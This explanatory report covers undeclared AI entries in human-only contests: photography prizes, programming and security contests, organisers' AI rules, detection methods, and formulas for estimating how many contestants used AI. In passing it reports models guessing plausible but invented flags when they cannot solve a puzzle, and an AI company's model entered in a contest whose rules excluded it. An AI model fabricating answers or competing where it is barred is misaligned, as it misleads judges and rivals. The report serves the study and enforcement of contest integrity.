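# Undeclared AI entrants in human-only competitions and what they reveal

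## What human-only contests measure and how AI enters them

An undeclared AI entry is work made wholly or partly by an AI system but entered in a contest as a person's work. One such entry won first prize in a public photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China. The picture showed three sanitation workers resting on a roadside bench while one of them poured out water. Li (2026) reports in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* that once the picture circulated online, viewers pointed to garbled lettering on the uniforms, awkward hands and three suspiciously similar faces. These flaws were already visible when the judges chose the winner. On 14 July 2026 the city's federation of literary and art circles confirmed that AI had generated the image. According to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026), the federation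 revoked the award, struck the work from the official record and suspended the contest.

Programming contests, art and fiction prizes, academic peer review, mathematics olympiads and forecasting tournaments all face some version of this problem, though some are much more exposed than others.

### What a ranking measures

A contest ranks entrants by their work, such as a program, a photograph or a proof. Other people then treat the ranking as evidence of who is the better programmer or who deserves the university place. That inference holds only if the entrants worked unaided, or at least with no more help than the rules allow everyone.

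AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, chose the finalists for the algorithm division of its 2026 world finals from a year of earlier rounds. Anyone who placed in the top 30 of a round earned points, and AtCoder invited the twelve people with the highest totals to Tokyo. An undeclared AI system that finished seventh in one round would have moved everyone below it down a place, pushed one person out of the top 30, and possibly changed who was invited.

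Each contest's rules define what "unaided" means, and sometimes they are vague. At the 2026 Maryland State Fair, an AI-altered photograph of a ram won a special category that allowed entrants to "embellish" their pictures (Bensimon, 2026, *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest*). It is hard to say that the winner cheated under those rules, and the fair wrote new ones on generative AI after the outcry.

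When AI help becomes common, a contest's scores can stop separating the top entrants, even if nobody identifies a cheat. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studied six years of records from picoCTF, an online contest at Carnegie Mellon University in which teams solve computer-security puzzles for points. In 2021, 5,150 points separated the first team from the fiftieth. In 2026, all of the top fifty teams solved every puzzle, and only their finishing times set them apart. The median time before some team first solved a hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026.

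The platform cannot detect what tools people use, so the case for AI as the cause rests on ruling out other explanations. Kearns and colleagues judge that the puzzles were no easier than before. They argue that leaked answers would have produced late bursts of solutions among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 speed-up began as soon as the contest opened. They also reject the explanation that the field was simply more talented, because returning players improved their relative standing less often than earlier cohorts had. This last argument is weaker, since a larger and less specialised intake could produce the same pattern. Whatever caused the tie at the top, a score shared by fifty teams cannot show which of them is best at security, and finishing time may reflect how well a team automates its work.

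### Five kinds of entry

A contest result's value as evidence depends on who made the work and who knew about it. In the Hohhot case, a person entered AI work under a human name. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) describes a similar case in Nikon's 2026 contest for films taken through a microscope, where the winner lost the title after scientists spotted signs of AI-generated footage. When AI help is hidden, the person's own share of the work is often unclear. In the same week as the Hohhot announcement, a piece of calligraphy lost its second prize in Dongguan, southern China. Its author denied that AI had made the whole piece, and claimed to have written the poem and produced the lettering in Photoshop. *AI作品接连获奖风波背后* (徐, 2026) reports that the organisers concluded otherwise.

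In other cases an AI system does the competing and a person only operates the account. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent 2025 "quietly entering" Claude in cybersecurity contests meant mainly for people. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that the project began casually, when Keane Lucas, a member of the company's red team (staff who test its models for dangerous abilities), was in a hotel, noticed that picoCTF had started and wondered whether Claude could solve some of the puzzles. Claude went on to enter seven contests, one of which was an open match between AI and human teams. Anthropic does not say which organisers of the other six knew that Claude was competing.

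An organiser's permission changes the ethics of entering an AI, but rivals may still not know they are competing against one. In May 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI ran its programming agent in a live AtCoder contest with AtCoder's consent. The agent finished 21st in a field of more than 1,000 people and appeared on the leaderboard as "fishylene", according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Rivals who had not heard about the arrangement could not have identified it as an AI from the username.

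In a blind entry, the concealment is part of a planned test. Someone in charge knows which entries are AI work, hides this from the judges or opponents, and compares the results afterwards. A fiction prize could, for instance, slip ten machine-written stories into a pile of 200 and count how many reach the shortlist. Because the organiser knows which stories were planted, they can see the failures as well as the successes. Undeclared entries usually become known only when somebody catches them.

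Some contests include AI entrants openly. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* announced an exhibition match against an agent from OpenAI, with a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen for a person who beat the agent and also came first. The agent solved all five problems and finished ahead of every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, but the finalists could still win the human title. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* sets out a plan to split its longer optimisation contests into a "With AI" division and a human-only division, in which entrants may not use generative AI.

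Entrants can also pass off human work as AI. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray (a pseudonym) entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, an international photography competition. He had taken it at dawn on a beach in Aruba, where a flamingo scratching its belly had bent its neck so that it appeared headless from his angle. Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won* points out that such odd anatomy had become a trademark of AI images. Astray saw the opportunity only when he examined the picture afterwards. The jury gave it third place, and it won the People's Vote award by public vote. When Astray told the organisers the photograph was real, they disqualified it and gave third place to another image. Their director, Lily Fierman, called his statement important and timely but did not want to deprive other artists of the chance to win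 in the AI category.

Astray (2024), in *I won an AI image award with a real photo*, drew three lessons from this: nature still outdoes the machine, people's brains have not adjusted to AI images, and such images have become indistinguishable from depictions of reality. The episode only weakly supports the claim about nature, because the jury preferred two other entries. It also doesn't test whether people can tell real pictures from generated ones, because Astray picked a photograph that looked like a machine's mistake. His point about expectations is better supported. Astray does not blame the jurors, who came from Christie's, Getty Images, the New York Times and similar places, because they had no reason to expect a real photograph in an AI category. Judges mostly trust a category's label, and the judges in Hohhot may well have done the same.

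### How the five fields differ

Only some programming contests are supervised. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *FAIR* how organisers of the major onsite finals search contestants at the door and seat them at machines with no internet access. The weekly online rounds, which people enter from home, have no such controls. Fiction prizes depend on scarce human attention. For the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a team of readers and then a five-judge panel cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026).

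| Field | What entrants submit | Who judges it | Supervision | When the right answer becomes known | What a place is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Code that solves set problems | Software that runs the code on hidden tests | Strict at major finals, little or none online | Almost at once: the software returns a verdict during the contest | A rating, prize money, job offers, sometimes help with university admission |
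| Art, photography and fiction prizes | A finished work | Readers or selectors, then a jury | None while the entrant makes the work | Never: there is no right answer | Money, publication or exhibition, reputation |
| Academic peer review | A paper, and the referees' reports on it | Referees, then an editor or programme committee | None | Often years later, if at all | Publication, which counts towards jobs and grants |
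| Mathematics olympiads | Written proofs | Mathematicians with a marking scheme | Strict, in an exam hall | The setters know it beforehand; contestants learn it afterwards | Medals, and help with university admission |
| Forecasting tournaments | Probabilities for future events | A scoring formula | Usually none | When the event happens or the deadline passes, often months later | Prize money, standing as a forecaster |

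How easily entrants can use AI depends largely on supervision. When the right answer becomes available also matters, though less obviously. Instant verdicts let an AI system, like a person, submit, fail and try again. Contests limit this with penalties, such as the 20 minutes that the International Collegiate Programming Contest adds for each wrong submission. Stories and photographs have no right answer to check against, so organisers must argue from the work itself, or from drafts and original files. Forecasting is unusual because nobody knows the answer when entries close, which makes it attractive for comparing people with bots.

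### Ratings and the arithmetic of a hidden entrant

A rating is a number for a contestant's strength relative to others, which a contest platform updates after each result. Most such systems descend from the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose A has 1,800 points and B has 1,600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. The system expects A to win roughly three times in four. After the game it adds K × (S − E) to A's rating, where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K = 20, a win brings A about 5 points and a loss costs about 15.

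Now suppose B secretly uses an AI system that plays at a strength of 2,400, while B's account still shows 1,600. An honest opponent, also rated 1,600, loses to B. Because the two ratings are equal, the formula gives the opponent an expected score of 0.5 and deducts 10 points for the loss. Against a rating of 2,400, the expected score would have been 0.01 and the deduction a fifth of a point. The honest player therefore loses an extra 9.8 points, which the rating system treats as a decline in skill.

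The same formula works for a contest with many entrants if one treats it as a set of pairings and adds up the chances that each rival finishes ahead. In an invented field of 100 people rated 1,600, an additional contestant rated 2,400, the grandmaster threshold on the programming platform Codeforces, can expect to finish about second. If ten of the hundred use AI of strength 2,400, that contestant's expected place drops to about seventh. An average contestant also drops five places, from about 51st to 56th, and will hardly notice, but the same drop may well mean that the strong contestant misses out on a prize.

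How often that happens depends on prevalence, the share of all entries that used forbidden AI help. Organisers see only what their checks find, so they cannot observe prevalence directly. If 50 entries in 1,000 used such help, prevalence is 5%. A check that catches 40 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 80%. Any of the 950 honest entries that it flags is a false positive, meaning human work wrongly judged to be AI work. An accusation can do harm even when it fails. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that the Caine Prize for African Writing cleared its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Kundizeza, only after a public dispute.

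### Two questions

Every AI entry, declared or not, raises the questions of what its result shows about AI's ability and how the entry affects the measurement of people.

Judging an AI system's ability from a contest requires a human baseline, the human results to compare it with, and small choices about whom to count change that baseline. Claude came 297th in picoCTF 2025, which is in the top 3% of the 10,460 registered teams but only in the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one puzzle. One also needs the denominator, the number of AI attempts behind a reported success, including those that failed. The picoCTF result alone would give a very different picture of Claude models than the full set of seven results that Anthropic published. By Anthropic's figures, Claude finished in the top quarter three times, came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in two network-defence contests, and solved nothing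 in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events.

The set-up can also lower or raise an AI's result. Claude made its slowest progress at picoCTF while a researcher was pasting puzzles into a chat window by hand, and did far better once it had an operating system with security tools. In the first defence contest, the organisers' attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams. Outsiders seldom learn these details when an AI entry is undeclared.

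Contamination can occur when test material reaches a model before the test, and a good result may then reflect memory more than skill. Anthropic valued live contests partly because their puzzles were new. Contamination also occurs when AI work enters records that people take to be human, because next year's human baseline may then include AI results.

Human contestants' results can lose value even when no one has accused them of anything. The University of Waterloo's Canadian Computing Competition normally ranks its top students in public, and a strong performance can help with admission to the university's mathematics faculty. In 2025 it published no official results because, its co-chairs said, many students had submitted code they had not written, "relying instead on forbidden external help" (The Logic, 2025). That help could have come from friends or chatbots. Students who had written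 their own code also received no official ranking.

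## How programming contests decided what AI use to allow

The Canadian Computing Competition's ban on outside help did not protect its 2025 ranking, and it withheld the results. Organisers also have to decide which kinds of AI help to forbid, how to define them, and what to do about contestants they cannot watch. They can ban AI outright, permit a few narrow uses, split the field into divisions, allow everything, stop publishing a ranking, or hold the contest in person and control the computers. Contests have tried or planned all six, and some have changed their approach within months because models improved faster than organisers expected.

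### The Codeforces rule

Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov published *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* on 14 September 2024. He wrote that neural networks had until recently struggled with the site's simplest tasks but now performed too well to ignore.

The AI rule applies during rated rounds, both to registered contestants and to people who solve the problems "out of competition". The published text also covers some unrated rounds, which the first draft did not mention. The text does not make clear whether the announcement of such a round must mention the AI rule or only say that the round is unrated. Outside contests, people may use AI as they like.

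During a round, contestants may use AI to translate the problem statement, as long as the tool does not interpret or summarise it. They may use code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot for syntax and minor suggestions. They may also have AI write simple routine code, such as functions that read the input and print the output.

Contestants may not give an AI system the problem statement, a summary, an excerpt or a sub-problem to get code or a description of the solution. They also may not ask AI to fix a program that the judging software has rejected. A broader clause forbids any AI help with understanding, logic or decisions that "substitutes your own reasoning". Anyone in doubt should ask the organisers.

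Under the last clause, Codeforces treats matching code from two contestants as evidence of cheating unless that code was on the public internet before the round. Without the clause, two people who had each asked the same chatbot could have defended themselves by saying, truthfully, that they had not copied from each other. Commenters pointed out within days that the clause could miss cheating because a model can write different code for each person who asks. MikeMirzayanov replied that the site had never been able to tell whether a contestant was working alone or with a large team. "We cannot enforce all the rules strictly," he conceded, but Codeforces had kept holding contests and he hoped most people would keep following the rules.

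Other commenters raised cases that the rule doesn't clearly cover. One asked how getting a model to write out Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, differed from copying it from a file prepared at home, as many regulars do. Another asked about using AI to convert a finished Python program into C++, a faster language.

### AtCoder's algorithm contests

AtCoder at first let contestants use AI in its hardest algorithm series, the AtCoder Grand Contest. The organisers assumed they could pick problems no AI would solve on its own. On 28 September 2025, in the series' 73rd contest, an AI system solved the third of the four problems.

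maroonrk (2025), who administers the series and wrote that contest, apologised the same day. The administrator had tried the problems on GPT-5 Pro, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, until the account reached its query limit, and the model had failed. The final wording of the third problem had gone through only two of those tests, though maroonrk doubted that this was the root cause. As far as maroonrk knew, only paid AI plans could solve the problem, so contestants who had not paid were at a disadvantage.

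Since no rule forbade AI, maroonrk felt that cancelling the rating changes would be "an ex post facto law", punishing people for something that was legal when they did it. The contest stayed rated, but maroonrk promised to ban AI from future contests, and AtCoder would hold more of them to dilute the effect. The episode counts against allowing AI and setting harder problems, because that works only while setters can predict what models will fail at, and maroonrk admitted being unable to do so.

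AtCoder's (2025) rules for its Beginner, Regular and Grand contests ban AI use except for translation, even for unrated participants. A contestant who translates a problem statement with a chatbot must paste in a paragraph supplied by AtCoder that instructs the model to translate the statement and output nothing else. Tools that can only translate do not need this prompt.

A list of examples settles several points that Codeforces left open. Contestants must switch off AI code completion and may not use AI to summarise the statement, explain a compilation error, look for a bug or convert a program between programming languages. However, they may bring code that AI wrote before the contest began, so they can arrive with a large AI-written library.

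AtCoder still permits ordinary web searches, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and mathematical software such as WolframAlpha. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, and AtCoder asks contestants to "take care not to view such content". It seems difficult to check whether they comply. AtCoder says the rules are based on AI's abilities in October 2025 and expects to revise them.

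### AtCoder's heuristic contests

In AtCoder's heuristic contests, entrants look for the best solution they can find to a problem that can't practically be solved perfectly, such as planning delivery routes. Short contests last a few hours, and long ones last more than a week. AtCoder (2025) set looser AI rules for these contests in June 2025. Entrants could ask a chatbot to suggest strategies, write code from a description and fix bugs.

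The June rule forbade setting up a system that has AI generate many candidate programs and automatically keeps the best. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* called the ban preventive, because research had shown the technique to be extremely powerful in short contests, where computing resources could then matter more than the contestant. An agent built by Sakana AI later won one of these contests against 804 people, at a computing cost of $1,300, according to Sakana AI.

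That rule relied on a difference between chatting with a model and running an automated loop, which had largely disappeared by mid-2026. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services, given only a standard prompt, had begun to write a program, run it on test cases and improve it repeatedly. A contestant could therefore break the rule without knowing it. AtCoder first planned to allow such services in long contests because users cannot easily tell what happens inside them. On 30 July 2026 it struck out that passage and asked contestants about separate divisions.

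AtCoder's ban on AI in short heuristic contests took effect on 29 August 2026. Entrants may still use set prompts to translate the problem statement and to convert AtCoder's tools into another programming language. They may also use completion features from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains. AtCoder bans these features in algorithm contests, because a comment typed into the code can work as a prompt. It tolerates this possible loophole in heuristic contests because the programs are much longer, so typing every line would be a heavy burden, and because completion responds at once, without the long reasoning that a chatbot can do. AtCoder's other reason for the ban was that expensive AI plans buy stronger models, more reasoning time and more attempts.

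AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), which closed on 17 August, proposed two divisions for long contests. Both would work on the same problem and appear in one table, with a marker beside each name, but each would have its own ratings. The AI division would admit general chat services and exclude purpose-built agents such as Sakana AI's, because AtCoder wants a contest between people, not between AI developers. The survey left open whether a chat service's own improvement loops would be allowed.

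The argument for separate AI and human-only divisions is that long contests need a lot of code, and a total ban might exclude people who now program with AI every day. Organisers of other platforms gave Pan and colleagues arguments against divisions. One warned that an AI division favours people who can afford premium models. Another said the human-only division would still have problems with hidden cheating and false accusations.

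AtCoder had been considering the divisions, and by its August announcement it was planning them, with a date to be announced later. It does not appear to have set a date by early December 2026. It is also considering human-only rules, or much tighter limits on AI, for its onsite heuristic finals.

AtCoder does not expect the short-contest ban to be permanent. It thinks that writing large amounts of code without AI will become uncommon, and it doubts that it should shorten the list of permitted features every time models improve. One idea is to provide an official AI service with a fixed allowance and ban all others. This would remove most of the advantage of a larger budget, as long as nobody secretly used a better model.

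### Five borderline cases

Pan and colleagues interviewed 37 contestants, problem setters, coaches and platform organisers between May and August 2025, and asked each to judge five uses of AI during a contest. The table compares the answers with the three rules described above.

| Use of AI during a contest | What interviewees thought | Codeforces, September 2024 | AtCoder algorithm contests, October 2025 | AtCoder short heuristic contests, August 2026 |
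|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem | Nearly all accepted it | Yes, if the tool only translates | Yes, with a set prompt or a translation-only tool | Yes, with a set prompt |
| Code completion | Most accepted it | Yes, for syntax and minor suggestions | No | Yes, with named products |
| Writing template code | Most called it cheating, but some accepted templates made beforehand | Yes, if simple | No, though entrants may bring AI-written code | Only through the named completion products |
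| Checking a program before submitting it | All condemned it | Unclear | No | No |
| Asking for a conceptual hint | Most called it a violation | No, if the entrant gives the AI the problem; otherwise unclear | No | No |

The interviewees condemned the fourth use most strongly, but the Codeforces rule does not name it. The rule bans asking AI for help after the judging software rejects a program. A contestant who asks before submitting has not yet had a rejection, and can avoid the penalty for a wrong submission. The broad clause against using AI in place of one's own reasoning probably covers this, but a contestant could dispute it.

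The rule is similarly unclear about template code. A function that reads input is plainly simple, but a segment tree, a standard structure for answering questions about stretches of a list, takes more skill to write and may or may not count as simple. One contestant told Pan and colleagues about having AI write this kind of code before contests, a practice many would accept.

People's views on AI hints depended partly on how they saw the contest. A few elite contestants thought it acceptable to discuss ideas with a model when stuck on the hardest problem. One platform organiser agreed, asking "if it is only discussion, why not?" The same organiser was the only interviewee who wanted legal action against cheats.

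AtCoder's algorithm rules leave fewer gaps because they forbid any AI use they do not list. They are also harsher, since a beginner cannot ask an AI what an error message means. The organisers in the study said they could not reliably detect any of the five uses in a live online contest. Precise definitions are therefore useful mainly to people who want to comply and for settling cases where someone confesses or gets caught.

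Pan and colleagues also surveyed 207 contestants. About 40% would allow minor AI help such as translation and completion, and 37% would not. They split almost equally over a tiered system, which bans AI in lower divisions and allows it for routine work in top ones. One platform in the study already runs such a system. Requiring contestants to declare any AI use was far more popular, with 76% in favour. Declarations would help readers interpret the results, although contestants who used AI improperly would have the least reason to declare it.

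These opinions come from volunteers recruited on forums and social media, 92% of them men. The interviews took place before the AtCoder Grand Contest incident, which may have hardened views since.

### Bans in security contests

Security contests such as picoCTF are called capture-the-flag contests because solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string, the flag. Teams have traditionally been allowed to use any tool they like, so an AI ban is a bigger change here than on Codeforces, where people were already supposed to work alone.

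LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, from a contest hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, bans chatbots, agents and code completion and allows only machine translation. The organisers argue that the best way to win had become tuning an AI agent instead of learning about security. They also say that beginners are discouraged from learning when their peers get a chatbot to solve a puzzle in one go, and that authors lose the will to write puzzles.

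LakeCTF's organisers considered two softer rules: allowing only free models, and allowing AI but not agents. They thought both sensible but preferred a rule that everyone would understand and that would leave no resentment about who had used what. They also feared that free models would soon be good enough to solve the puzzles. They say they won't enforce the ban. Teams play on their own computers and could run a model there without anyone noticing. Teams could always share flags secretly too, and the organisers chose to trust them on both.

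RITSEC, a contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried strict policing of AI use in 2026, as the person in charge of its puzzles describes on sylvie.fyi (2026). Some puzzles would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time, so the organisers looked more closely at very fast solutions. Teams had to submit each answer, or flag, as soon as they found it, so they could not claim to have saved several up. The organisers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Honest teams did so enthusiastically, while most of the others sent polished documents written by AI.

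Most disqualifications were for invented flags. A model that cannot solve a puzzle will often guess a plausible flag, and some teams submitted these guesses without reading them. RITSEC disqualified these teams before questioning them, and questioned only those that appealed. It never disqualified anyone for speed alone.

RITSEC disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, although it examined only those near the top of various rankings. Thirty-six of the world's 50 highest-ranked teams entered, and 28 of them were disqualified. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded. That is weak evidence of a low error rate, because the organisers reviewed their own decisions and some wrongly accused teams may not have appealed. The appeals also revealed that on some teams a few members had used AI and lied about it to their teammates, and that other teams had never read the rules.

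The published rule banned using AI "to autonomously solve challenges", but the organisers meant that contestants could ask a chatbot to explain a general concept and could not show it any part of a puzzle. A team that had read the rule, pasted one confusing function into a chatbot and done the rest itself could honestly have thought it was complying.

Two of the banned teams appeared to belong to AI companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic had been entering contests since 2025, but this contest's rules expressly excluded its model. According to the organiser, someone from Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

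RITSEC's methods depended on models making obvious mistakes and on teams failing to notice them. The organiser doubted that the methods would still work in a year. Shortly before, another contest, KalmarCTF, had simply let teams that declared little use of AI appear on a separate scoreboard. No prizes depended on that scoreboard, so teams had little reason to lie.

### Allowing everything, or dropping the ranking

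ISUCON, a Japanese contest, gives teams eight hours to make a slow web service run as fast as possible. Its 2026 organisers discussed several times whether to ban or limit AI, then decided to allow all uses of it. whywaita (2026), one of the problem setters, gives two reasons in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*: a complete ban was impossible in practice, and ISUCON had always held that the fastest team should win by whatever means.

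The setters knew that coding agents could quickly beat past winning scores, and feared that spending on agents would decide the contest. So they set a problem that nobody could solve from the code alone. The service ran on servers in three simulated regions, with a tenth-of-a-second delay whenever data passed between them, and some faults showed up only in the logs or on the servers. Someone had to work out what was worth fixing and direct the agents to it. 662 teams completed at least one scored run.

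In *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON*, a team's report on the contest, ikura-hamu (2026) describes how the three members each ran their own agents and borrowed the best ideas from one another. They did this because a single agent tends to keep making small improvements and miss a large one. The agents posted messages in a Discord chat to take turns deploying their changes. AI wrote most of the code, as well as the report's list of improvements.

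When a contest allows all AI use, organisers don't have to police it and contestants avoid suspicion. It also means that an ISUCON result now reflects how well a team directs its AI agents, and perhaps how many it can afford. An employer may want people who can direct agents well, but the result would be poor evidence of what the same three people could do unaided.

In 2025, Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, removed its main ranking, a global leaderboard that had listed the fastest solvers of each day's puzzle for ten years. *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI* (Cassel, 2025) presents the removal as one of several changes meant to discourage AI.

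The creator, Eric Wastl, gives other reasons on the site's question page. He writes that the leaderboard was a major source of stress for him, for the infrastructure and for many users. Some people went far outside the spirit of the contest, and a few attacked the site by flooding it with traffic. Others wrongly concluded that they were worse programmers because their times were slower. In a separate answer about AI, he compares using it to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf.

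AI may still have contributed. According to the Wikipedia article *Advent of Code*, Wastl had asked people in 2023 not to let AI solve puzzles unattended until the day's leaderboard was full. AI is therefore a plausible part of what he calls an "ever-growing problem", but he does not name it as the cause. Advent of Code (2026) still has no global leaderboard. It does have private ones, and the people who run them decide whether members may use AI.

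There is much less to gain by cheating when a contest has no global ranking. A puzzle series can do without one because most people do the puzzles for practice or fun, but a contest that selects finalists or helps universities choose students needs some kind of ranking.

### Controlling the machines

Such contests have the strongest case for supervision. Searches and offline machines make AI help very hard to get at the major onsite finals, but other contests use simpler controls. The Australian Maths Trust's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements* (2025) lets school students bring textbooks and printed code to its informatics olympiad, but limits each student to one computer and bans phones, tablets and smartwatches.

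Tens of thousands of people enter online programming rounds every weekend, and no organiser could seat them all in supervised rooms. One problem setter suggested to Pan and colleagues that platforms should instead make everyone write code in the same locked-down browser or editor. A platform organiser objected that this would be costly, would break on some computers and would need endless updates as cheats found ways around it. It would also burden people with slow connections or old machines, and it could not stop anyone from consulting a phone.

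A contestant in the same study proposed an "audit lottery", in which a random sample of entrants would have to explain their code after each round. RITSEC asked for explanations only from teams it already suspected. Random selection would also include entrants who had given no cause for suspicion, so nobody would need to take the request as an accusation.

### Whether an unenforceable ban is worth having

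In most online contests, then, a ban depends largely on people choosing to obey it. The obvious objection is that it hurts only honest contestants, who give up a powerful tool and lose their places to rivals who keep using it. One respondent in Pan and colleagues' survey called such rules "essentially self-deception".

AI use in Codeforces Global Round 29 also misled honest contestants about which problems to attempt. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, wrote that a very hard problem worth 4,500 points received more correct solutions than the 3,000-point problem before it because people had used AI on it. Many honest contestants saw the live standings, assumed the harder problem was easy and skipped ones they might have solved. One of them commented under Um_nik's post that this had been "a very stupid decision". Codeforces later removed many of the suspect solutions, but Um_nik, speaking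 unofficially, thought some of the methods were questionable and suspected that several honest solutions had been removed by mistake.

Um_nik nevertheless defends the ban, arguing that people cheated long before AI and that honest contestants will have to adapt, such as by checking who has solved a problem before trusting the number of solutions. LakeCTF and MikeMirzayanov reason similarly. Their contests already had rules that nobody could fully enforce, and enough people followed them to make the contests worth holding.

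A ban also gives organisers grounds to act when they catch someone. Codeforces could remove AI solutions after its round. AtCoder had no such rule at its 73rd Grand Contest and felt obliged to let the results stand.

Whether a ban changes behaviour is harder to establish. In the survey, 89% of contestants agreed that using AI in a contest is essentially cheating, and 88% said they would follow the organisers' rules, but only about 61% trusted organisers to enforce them fairly. The 88% is probably too high, because people tend to understate their own misconduct. Pan and colleagues' analysis of contest logs also suggests that official penalties miss much of the cheating. Still, the survey suggests that the community largely shares the norm but doubts that others are keeping to it.

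RITSEC is weaker evidence against relying on norms than it seems. Most of the leading teams that entered broke the AI ban, but capture-the-flag players had always been free to use any tool, and the ban required them to change their habits for a single weekend. Solving the problems yourself has long been the norm in programming contests, so an AI ban there extends a rule that contestants already accepted. It probably works best in rounds where little is at stake beyond a rating. Where money or a university place depends on the result, contestants have more reason to break the rule, and breaking it does more harm to those who follow it.

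## Estimating how many contestants used AI without saying so

RITSEC disqualified about one team in eight, but its organisers looked only at teams near the top of the rankings, so nobody knows how many of the others broke the AI ban. Organisers of most other contests know even less. The number of people caught depends on how well the checks work as well as on how many people cheated.

### Correcting the number caught

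Suppose a contest's check flags 2% of entrants. Let p be prevalence, s the check's sensitivity, and e its false-positive rate, the share of honest entrants that it flags. The flagged share f is then the sum of the correct and the mistaken flags:

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Solving for p gives

p = (f − e)/(s − e)

If a check flags 200 of 10,000 entrants, the estimated number of AI users depends heavily on how many of them it catches. With 0.1% of honest entrants flagged and 10% of AI users caught, prevalence is 0.019/0.099, or about 19%. The flags then consist of 192 of about 1,920 AI users, plus eight honest entrants. If the check catches 50% of AI users instead, prevalence is only about 4%, and the flags consist of 190 of about 380 AI users, plus ten honest entrants.

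The table gives the estimated prevalence for other error rates when a check flags 2% of the field.

| Share of AI users the check catches | No false positives | 0.1% of honest entrants flagged | 1% of honest entrants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| 25% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

If the false-positive rate is also 2%, the formula gives a prevalence of zero, because false positives alone could account for every flag. A negative estimate means at least one input is wrong.

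Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test is imperfect, and it also applies to estimates of how many peer reviews AI wrote. But contest organisers seldom have confirmed cases to try their test on, while medical researchers can usually use patients whose condition is already known.

### Why the error rates are uncertain

Codeforces staff can see only the programs contestants submit, not their conversations with chatbots. In March 2026, explaining why the site had rejected an appeal against a ban, Vladosiya wrote that absolute proof was impossible in such cases, so some decisions rest on "red flags". In that case, the red flags included unusually fast solutions and unexplained changes in coding style. Staff may well judge such evidence correctly, but without confirmed cases they can't calculate how often they are right.

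According to internal summaries that another platform's stewards gave Pan and colleagues, the platform labelled fewer than 2% of entrants as cheats over ten recent contests and reversed only a handful of its thousands of penalties. Pan and colleagues put a normal participant's risk of being wrongly penalised at well below 0.01%. The true risk could be higher, because this estimate counts only the mistakes that the platform admitted, and the same stewards said that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed.

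An error can stay out of the appeal records if the contestant never appeals. A volunteer-run database had labelled one of the study's interviewees an AI cheat. The interviewee denied using AI directly and said the ideas had come from classmates in a school computer lab, but opened a new account instead of appealing. If the interviewee was telling the truth, they did cheat, but a count of AI users based on the database would wrongly include them.

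False-positive rates also differ between problems. Many platforms check for cheating by looking for similar code, but problems that take only a few lines to solve have few sensible solutions. Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, cites an analysis of Moss, a widely used program for comparing students' code. On some problems with solutions of about ten lines, Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar, although there was no evidence of cheating. A false-positive rate measured on long programs would be useless for problems like these.

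Similarity checks probably miss much AI use, as Codeforces commenters warned when the site published its AI rule. Dickey reports experiments in which ChatGPT's programs were often less similar to students' programs than the students' programs were to one another. A coordinator of beginner contests told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without ever being flagged automatically.

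An organiser could measure sensitivity by having trusted volunteers submit AI-assisted entries without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers flagged 12 of 60, the estimated sensitivity would be 20%. If they also flagged 2% of the whole field, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the estimated prevalence would be about 10%. With only 60 test entries, though, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%, which puts prevalence between 6% and 16%. Volunteers may also hide their AI use less carefully than people with something to gain.

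To estimate false positives, the organiser could run the check on rounds held before models could solve the problems, when every AI flag would be a mistake. Honest contestants' code has changed since then, perhaps partly because they now learn from AI, so this estimate would also be imperfect.

### What the Codeforces logs show

Pan and colleagues collected the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. The records cover 64 million submissions and 4.84 million participations (a person who enters ten rounds counts ten times). Codeforces removed about 2–3% of participants in Divisions 3 and 4, which are for the lowest-rated contestants, compared with 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1, the top division.

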